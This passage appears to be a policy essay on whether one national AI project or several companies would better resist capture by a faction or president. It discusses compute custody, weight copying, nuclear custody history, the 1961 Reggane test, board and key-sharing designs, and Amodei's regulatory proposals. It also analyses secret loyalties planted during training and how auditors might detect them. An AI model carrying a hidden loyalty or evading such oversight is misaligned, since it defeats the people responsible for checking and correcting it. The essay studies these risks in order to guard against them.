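These are rough estimates. DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

Custody is less dispersed than it looks with seven owners for five developers, because the developers increasingly rent from the same companies. SpaceX now rents capacity to Google and to Anthropic, which uses its Colossus 1 campus and part of Colossus 2. A faction that controlled SpaceX's data centres could therefore disrupt three developers at once, and one that controlled Google's would hold most of DeepMind's hardware and a good deal of Anthropic's. The case for separate companies depends on these rivals checking one another, but some of them now rely on each other's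 data centres.

A single data center can also supply a large share of its tenant's compute. In December 2025, New Carlisle had the computing power of about 470,000 H100s, or roughly 40% of what Anthropic was using. Epoch's estimate of Anthropic's total is uncertain, so the share could be anywhere from about a quarter to more than half.

The world's compute is physically spread out, though. The 13 large American sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* held only about 15% of it in late 2025, so a faction couldn't shut everyone else out by occupying a dozen buildings. It would do better to take over the systems a cloud company uses to manage all its sites, which makes the small number of administrators who run them a bigger weakness than the number of buildings.

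Merging the five developers wouldn't create a monopoly on compute either. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*, they were together using the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s, while chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. If a national project took over everything the five were using, about 70% of the world's AI compute would remain outside it. People could use the remaining compute to run openly published models, or any better weights they had kept. This protection may not last, because Epoch AI thinks the top developers may use a much larger share within a few years.

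Nobody has chosen sites for a national project. In 2025 the Energy Department offered four of its own properties for private AI data centres, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the Manhattan Project enriched uranium. A project set up in a hurry would more likely take over existing campuses than build new ones, which take years. The five largest planned sites in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) won't be finished until 2027 or 2028. A single project could also use several sites. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes companies' work on training models across several buildings and campuses.

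The machines might therefore stay where they are, under different guards and administrators. The three largest campuses operating in November 2026 were New Carlisle, Colossus 2 near Memphis, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Troops sent to seize all three today would have to go to different parts of the country and deal with three owners, and people would notice. In a national project, federal guards under one commander might already be at the gates, and one set of administrators might run every site.

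### Copying and theft

The owner of a chip can keep other people from using it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that models are much harder to withhold, because people can easily share them and one person's use doesn't limit anyone else's.

Spreading models across several companies makes a monopoly harder, but it also gives thieves more targets. If each of five companies had an independent 10% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 41%. A national project might be better guarded than a company, though its weights would be more valuable to thieves.

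A foreign intelligence service that wants any good model would prefer five targets to one. A domestic faction that wants a monopoly gains much less from theft, because the company it steals from still has the model afterwards.

Copying also makes a capture hard to undo. If loyal troops retook a data centre, the faction would lose the compute but might keep copies of the weights. Ordinary training already puts many copies of a model on different chips and saves many intermediate versions. Barnett says nobody has worked out how to prove that every copy is gone. He worries about governments hiding dangerous models from one another, but a court trying to disarm a defeated faction would have the same difficulty.

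### What a company can take back

A company can often close a customer's account if it dislikes how they use its model, but Anthropic couldn't do that to the Pentagon. In August the US District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that Anthropic's role ends when it provides a model to the department or its main contractor. After that, the company can't access, alter or shut down the model, or see what users type. The military's version of Claude includes a monitor that scores requests for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything.

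The delivered model also stays the same. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it in operations.

In practice, Anthropic gives its consent when it delivers the model. If it later learned that a faction was using Claude to plan a coup, it could sue, warn the public or withhold the next version, but the copy already delivered would keep working. Withholding the next version would hurt the faction only if it was still working on the coup once the old model was outdated.

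The same lack of access also makes it harder for a faction to seize power through Anthropic. If the company could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation, as Pentagon officials had warned, it could stop a president from abusing the model. But its chief executive, or a hacker who broke into the company, could use that ability to seize power. As things stand, Anthropic can influence a delivered model only through earlier training, which might have instilled a reluctance to help with mass surveillance or a secret loyalty that the department's tests could miss.

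Other suppliers may keep more control. OpenAI, for example, runs its own safety filters and could perhaps stop a use it noticed. A national project would have no outside supplier to withhold the next version, and that power would pass to the project's staff.

### Civilian custody of nuclear weapons

The United States once tried to keep its nuclear weapons out of the military's hands. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the civilian Atomic Energy Commission made the weapons and kept them in peacetime, unless the president ordered otherwise. *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15* (1961), sent to President John F. Kennedy's national security adviser, gives a short history of how that arrangement ended.

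The commission lost custody in steps. In 1950 some non-nuclear parts went to bases in Britain. The next year Truman authorised a transfer that the commission's chairman saw as ending its responsibility for part of the war reserve. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower let the military have nuclear parts to match the non-nuclear ones, which were useless without them. By 1956 the commission was appointing military officers as its "custodians".

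That year Eisenhower also approved the automatic transfer of the entire stockpile in an emergency. An agreement between the Atomic Energy Commission and the Department of Defense listed the commanders who could declare an emergency, including the head of Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers. They had to tell the president at once, but only after the transfer had begun. A revised agreement in 1960 ended the automatic transfers and left the decision to the Joint Chiefs of Staff or someone above them. The revision made little difference by then, because Eisenhower's orders for 1960 and 1961 left the commission with less than 10% of the stockpile.

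Presidents approved the transfers, largely so that the weapons would be ready if war came, and no general seized control. Officials could make the same argument about an AI system that the military used every day. If Congress gave custody of a national project to a civilian agency, soldiers might be running most of the machines ten years later.

Officials also looked for a way to let soldiers hold a weapon without being able to fire it. A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code, which higher command can keep elsewhere. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) records Kennedy's decision to buy these locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would use them. The dangers officials had in mind included "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" and "a Psychotic Attempt to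 Fire One", according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents.

How well a lock works depends on the people who keep the code. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that for years the Air Force set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, which the Air Force denies. The locks also don't restrain a president, and neither does the rest of American nuclear procedure.

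Sastry and colleagues describe a similar lock for AI, in which chips would start a large job only after several parties had approved it with cryptographic keys. They call the idea speculative and think only extreme dangers might justify it. The lock could stop one person from secretly training a disloyal model and make it harder for a faction to use the chips alone. But each party could also veto everyone else's work, so a faction that held a single key could block its rivals.

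### A nuclear test during a coup

On the night of 21 April 1961, four French generals who opposed independence for Algeria launched a coup in Algiers. At Reggane, in the Algerian Sahara, French scientists were preparing their country's fourth nuclear test. They had postponed it to 1 May because the device wasn't ready, but President Charles de Gaulle ordered them to carry it out sooner.

General Maurice Challe, one of the plotters, wanted the test delayed. According to the physicist Yves Rocard, Challe telephoned General Jean Thiry, who commanded the test, and asked him to keep the bomb for the rebels. Thiry hesitated for at least a day, then set the device off at dawn on 25 April. The coup had collapsed a few hours earlier, but nobody at Reggane knew that yet. The device produced less than one kiloton, while the scientists had expected 6 to 18.

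Historians disagree about why de Gaulle hurried the test. In 1968 Donald Brennan wrote that the French wanted to keep the device from the rebels. Arms Control Wonk's *A Nuclear Coup* (2012) points out that Brennan's two-page account relied largely on one unnamed participant. Brian Jenkins, a terrorism expert, later spoke to former French officials and dismissed the story.

Bruno Tertrais, who has studied the episode most closely, takes a position between them. Jadaliyya's *An Atomic "Adventure" in Empire* (2022) summarises his conclusion that the timing was partly political, but that no evidence shows the plotters seriously meant to seize the device. He thinks de Gaulle mainly wanted to show the French public, the army and the world that he was still in charge. The people at Reggane were more worried about security, because they weren't sure which side some of the troops there would take.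 This account seems the most convincing, because if de Gaulle had mainly feared a seizure, he could have had the device destroyed at once instead of waiting for suitable test conditions.

Whatever de Gaulle's motive, Thiry had to make the decision, because he had the bomb and two sets of superiors wanted opposite things. The director of a national AI project could be in the same position during a coup. With separate companies, several people would face that choice.

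The plotters could have done little with the device except boast about having it, because the equipment for assembling and firing it was in the test tower. A faction that seized a running AI model could use it immediately. Coded locks also suit bombs better than AI, since a country hopes never to use its nuclear weapons and can keep them locked for decades. A military might use an AI model thousands of times a day, so requiring an outside code for every request would stop the work. If one code unlocked the model for a month, a faction could use it until the month ended. A request to track the president's opponents could also look much like a request to track foreign spies.

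The comparison works better for compute, which is bulky, easy to count and in only one place at a time, but it fails for the weights because they can be copied. Thiry made sure that nobody else could have the device by exploding it. A project director could wipe every machine on the site and still not know whether someone had already left with a copy of the weights.

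## Whether design matters more than the number of projects

General Thiry had to choose alone at Reggane because France had put the bomb and the means of firing it under one commander. A country that merged its AI companies wouldn't have to copy that arrangement. One body could hold the model weights while another ran the data centres, and both might need a third body's approval before training a new model.

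Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would probably be a mistake, but they write in their note for Forethought that the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement seems "much more significant" than the difference between one project and several. The earlier arithmetic shows how this could be true. If five independent companies each give in 30% of the time, a faction succeeds 83% of the time when it needs only one of them and 16% when it needs three. A single project built well enough to give in only 10% of the time would be safer in both cases, though the companies would be safer against a faction that needed all five.

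But Hadshar and Davidson also suspect that a good national project and well-governed private companies are likely to occur together, because both depend on the federal government doing its job well. A government able to build a project that resisted capture by its own president could probably regulate companies well too. So the choice between a good project and badly governed companies may seldom arise.

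A safeguard is useful only if it is still in place when someone attempts a capture, so its value depends partly on who could cancel it, how quickly, and who would find out.

### Four conditions for a single project

Forethought's coup report advises against centralising AI development unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. It sets four conditions for any project that goes ahead:

1. The government should prefer partnerships with private organisations to nationalisation, and let several organisations sell access to the project's models.
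2. Legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries should oversee the project.
3. Formal rules should require the AI to follow the law and forbid its use for the political gain of a person or party. They should also make the project share its best capabilities with several other parties.
4. Senior officials should be able to check one another, so that nobody can decide too much alone.

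The fourth condition is the easiest to cancel. A president who can dismiss every senior official can end their independence in a day, and perhaps only their colleagues would understand why they had gone. Courts, committees and allied governments are harder to dismiss, but they depend on the project for information. If the briefings stopped, they would know that something had changed but not what. More people would notice if the first condition were cancelled, because cutting off the organisations that sold access would also cut off their customers.

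### A board with the power to refuse

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives a much more detailed plan for how a national project would be organized internally. It mainly addresses the risk of humans losing control of AI and leaves the concentration of power outside its scope, but several of its proposals would also affect how easily a faction could capture the project.

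Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with binding authority over the project. Engineers would need its approval before and after the main stage of training, before anyone used the model inside the project, and before the model got access to more systems, data or computing power. Each time, they would have to present evidence that convinced a supermajority of the board that going ahead was safe. Appointments could work as they do at the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

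After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could probably dismiss these members at will. The public would hear about the dismissals, but their effect would depend on how Congress had worded the law. If approval required two-thirds of the members in office and two of the five were opposed, the president could dismiss those two and get approval from the remaining three. If the law instead required four votes however many seats were filled, the same dismissals would leave the board unable to approve anything until the Senate confirmed replacements. The dismissals would then stop the project, provided the staff obeyed the law.

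A larger gap is that the board would judge only technical safety. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board this way because one that also decided how to use AI would hold too much power. But a model that reliably did whatever the president asked, including tracking political opponents, might pass every checkpoint. Congress could narrow the gap by requiring the engineers to show that a model puts the law above any person's orders.

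Any engineer who feared an imminent danger could also halt a training run. Keeping it halted would require approval from increasingly senior people, with the board deciding last. The president could also order a halt. Both kinds of order would go through one designated member of staff, which is simple and quick in an emergency but means a plotter would need to control only that person.

Engineers with less urgent objections could use a dissent channel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear power plants, refers such disputes to a panel of three people, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command. Hastings-Woodhouse would copy this panel and let engineers stay anonymous by having a surrogate speak for them. The project's internal auditors might sit on the panel, perhaps under a special inspector general. But a panel that reported directly to Congress would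 be harder to silence, given how easily Trump dismissed other inspectors general. In a classified project, an internal panel could stop working without anybody outside noticing.

The plan also provides for a separate office, perhaps in the Defense Department, to prepare for crises such as an attempt by people inside the project to seize power. Such an attempt might require emergency shutdowns or military intervention. These measures could stop a project director, but a president trying to seize power would command both the planners and the troops.

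### A project that does only the first stage

In pre-training, a model learns general knowledge and skills from enormous amounts of data. Post-training then shapes its behaviour and prepares it for particular kinds of work. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that a central project might do only pre-training and safety testing. It would have to provide several private companies with models nearly as good as its best, and the companies would adapt these models and sell access to them. A stricter version would bar the project from every other activity, including lobbying and selling services.

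This design does well on two of the three questions. The companies would hold the weights themselves, so the project couldn't easily take back what it had delivered. If it stopped delivering, they would know as soon as the next model was late.

The project would still have the newest model first and most of the compute for training. It would also need to do some post-training, to test the models for danger and to build AI systems that help with its research. Its director would therefore have the staff and tools to adapt a model for private use, and could secretly break the rule against doing so. A secret loyalty planted during pre-training might reach every company at once. The companies could look for it in the weights, but they would have slightly weaker AI to help them and might not see the training records.

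A similar sharing rule could apply to separate companies. If one company threatened to pull far ahead, Forethought proposes making it sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods. The rivals would remain behind, but probably close enough to understand the leader's models.

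### An international project

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, proposes that several democracies share a single project. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* models it on Intelsat, which the United States and other countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries important to the chip supply: Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. They would ban the most advanced training outside the project and hire one or more companies to do the work.

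The United States would have 52% of the votes and the other eight founders 15% between them. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions would include when to deploy a model and what limits to put on its behaviour, such as a rule against loyalty to any one country or person. Without votes from newer members, the United States would need all eight other founders to reach 67% and pass the two-thirds threshold. Any four founders could block a major decision.

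That protection depends on details MacAskill hasn't settled. His draft treaty leaves out the requirement for two-thirds of the founders to agree. It also lets companies buy non-voting shares from the 23% set aside for new investors. If companies bought all 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 out of 77, or 68%, and could make major decisions alone. The list of major decisions doesn't include who may use an unreleased model inside the project, so American officials might be able to give themselves exclusive access by an ordinary vote.

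The founders would share custody of the weights as well as votes. The project would encrypt the weights and divide the key among the nine founders, using a method such as Shamir's secret sharing, so that any five could recover it. A computer would choose a random curve that starts at the key's value, of a type that five points determine completely, and give each founder a different point on it. Four points fit every possible key equally well, so four founders acting together would learn nothing about the key.

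This would protect stored copies of the weights, but a data centre must load usable weights into its chips to run a model. Half of the project's compute would be in the United States, where a faction holding a site might copy the weights from the running machines. Leaders of all the founding countries would also have kill switches for the data centres. A president could send troops to disconnect the switches at American sites, perhaps within hours. The allies would probably notice, and would still have the other half of the compute.

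MacAskill worries that the United States might reject this arrangement. A more acceptable version would let each founding country destroy only the chips it owned, but then the allies couldn't destroy America's chips.

The plan's main attraction is that an American president couldn't dismiss the other member governments, such as the Dutch or Japanese. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* points out that if one member government became more authoritarian, the others could oppose it. This would help most against an American president. The leaders of the company that did the work might still build a secret loyalty into the AI, and no rival developer would exist to look for it.

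MacAskill also worries about bureaucracy and bad decisions in the project. He has become more hesitant about it since first writing the proposal, partly because he now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up its own progress only modestly.

### Safeguards for separate companies

The coup report considers contracts a particularly promising safeguard because they are fairly easy to arrange and a government can't rewrite one alone. It recommends contracts that let either side veto especially dangerous projects or uses. But an agency can still demand new terms or find another supplier, as the Pentagon did in 2026. A company also needs a way to enforce its veto, which Anthropic lacks once it has delivered a model to the military. A company that ran the model on its own machines could stop the work.

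For weapons, Forethought recommends safeguards beyond having several suppliers. It says no one person should be able to command enough military AI to carry out a coup. Human officers could each control a small group of machines, or orders to a large group could require approval from several people, possibly with a court able to veto unlawful orders. Each weapon should also have an off switch that doesn't depend on its AI model, so that the switch would still work if the model were disloyal.

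Auditors looking for secret loyalties would need access to a model's internal workings, its training data, and its code, including a record of who changed what. Developers could store a digital fingerprint of the finished weights in several places, so that auditors could detect any later change to the weights. Auditors would still need the training records, because the fingerprint wouldn't reveal a loyalty planted before it was taken.

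If an auditor missed something, an employee might still report it. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that American law protects contractors' employees who report "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. An engineer might struggle to prove that AI poses such a danger, because experts disagree about the risks. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

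Companies could also agree on limits that none of them will cross. The accord that six of them signed with Trump in September doesn't go that far. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that none of it is legally binding, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves". To help against capture, a limit would have to be specific enough for a breach to be obvious, such as a promise never to train a model that conceals whom it serves.

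The companies could then train their models to keep the same promise. Forethought wants AI systems to refuse to help anyone plant a secret loyalty or get around a developer's security. These refusals would matter more as AI replaced engineers who might have refused to help. But researchers sometimes have to build models with secret loyalties to study how to detect them. Forethought suggests logging and reviewing that work, or having several people approve it first.

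The table gives rough judgments of how easily somebody could cancel each safeguard.

| Safeguard | Who could cancel it | How quickly | Who would find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A veto in a contract | The agency, by changing supplier, or the company, by giving in | Weeks or months | Perhaps nobody outside, if the work is classified |
| Several military suppliers | The defence secretary | Years, once the weapons are in service | Suppliers that lose orders |
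| Outside auditors | The chief executive, unless a law requires audits | A day | The auditors |
| Whistleblower protection | Congress, or an employer willing to break the law | Months to repeal, a day to break | The employee, and perhaps a court |
| Limits that all companies share | Any company that breaks them | At once | Rivals, if auditors may report to them |

Of these, the use of several military suppliers would take the longest to cancel, because a president would have to replace equipment as well as change a rule.

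### Amodei's proposals of November 2026

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a law that would make some of these safeguards compulsory. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) bases the law on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a controlled pace for the most advanced models. The law would affect how easily a faction could take control, though Amodei doesn't present it as a defence against capture.

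Parekh describes a system in which public agencies, or outside testers they license, would examine the most advanced models. If a model became too capable for its safeguards, the government could block a training run inside a company as well as a public release. Evaluators would have the same kind of access as employees and work much as bank examiners do. Parekh thinks these powers together come close to requiring a licence to train, and calls this the most far-reaching idea in the essay.

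The speed limit would make a company wait before using a new model to build better ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The length of the wait could matter for capture. If a rival were three months behind, a 90-day wait would give it time to build a comparable model, which it could use to help audit the leader, before the leader could start using its own for research. With a 14-day wait, the rival would still be about eleven weeks from having that model when the leader started. Anthropic could also drop its voluntary wait at any time, though it has begun working with evaluators on its premises who might notice.

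If the government could block training, a company's chief executive who wanted to train a disloyal model would have to fool on-site examiners as well as the staff. But the same power could make capture easier for a president, because officials could hold back companies that had refused the president while letting a more compliant one go ahead. After a year, that company might be so far ahead that none of the others could act as a check on it.

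Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had warned against overly broad regulatory power before the June order against Fable 5, which came without a public explanation. A defined process would make abuse slower and more visible than that order was. But if the president can dismiss the head of the agency, the process offers limited protection unless a court can review each decision quickly.

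The rules also need to cover what happens when the agency does nothing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises an AI developer's plan for compulsory tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main testing body. Under the plan, the centre couldn't block a release, and a company could go ahead if the tests weren't finished by a deadline. A president could therefore weaken the check by cutting the centre's staff. If companies instead had to wait for approval however long it took, the president could punish one by leaving its application unanswered. A better rule might send overdue cases to a judge or a licensed outside tester.

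Even people who see an abuse may not object to it. Mike Masnick, of the technology site Techdirt, complained that venture capitalists had accused Joe Biden's administration of wanting to shut down powerful AI models, then cheered when Trump's did so in June. A president who stopped an unpopular company from training a model might get similar support.

The proposals are far from becoming law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that they were poorly received outside Anthropic. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that a bill would have to survive a presidential veto. Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, but Parekh notes that they named no government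 role and no means of enforcement.

### Whether a powerful project would obey its rules

Hadshar and Davidson object that a single project could ignore its rules once it had enough power, and their objection applies to all these designs. A board can vote against a training run, but somebody has to switch off the machines. If the director's AI systems do all the work, the board may find nobody willing and able to switch them off.

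Forethought's coup report concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but gives several reasons to adopt them anyway. Removing some would require the consent of another party, such as a company with a contract. Removing others would deprive powerful people of information or influence, and they could resist together. A leader would also find it harder to justify removing a safeguard that caused little expense or inconvenience. If a security rule slowed research by 30%, the director could abolish it in the name of efficiency, but that excuse would hardly work for a rule that barely slowed research.

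The report also argues that even powerful leaders should support these protections now, while none of them knows who will be in a position to seize power. This is less persuasive to people who already have a good idea of their chances. A president with three years left in office and a director with the best models might both prefer weak rules. The argument would be more persuasive before a merger, when no director has been chosen and several chief executives fear that a rival will get the job.

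These replies are strongest while other people can still do something about a breach, and they weaken as the project's lead grows. The safeguards most likely to survive a large lead leave something physical under others' control: weights with private companies, chips in allied countries, or weapons that run on another developer's AI. A faction would have to take these by force or sabotage, and somebody would probably notice. Each safeguard also partly reverses the merger, so a single project that used all three would have some of the protection that separate companies provide. Much of that protection would be lost if five companies rented from one cloud provider and needed one official's permission to train.

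Safeguards can also disappear before anyone attempts a capture. The Atomic Energy Commission lost custody of America's nuclear weapons to the military through a series of lawful transfers. A national AI project could similarly lose its safeguards through a series of exceptions that each seem reasonable. Congress could slow this down by making each exception expire after a few months unless both houses renewed it, so its supporters would have to keep defending it in public.
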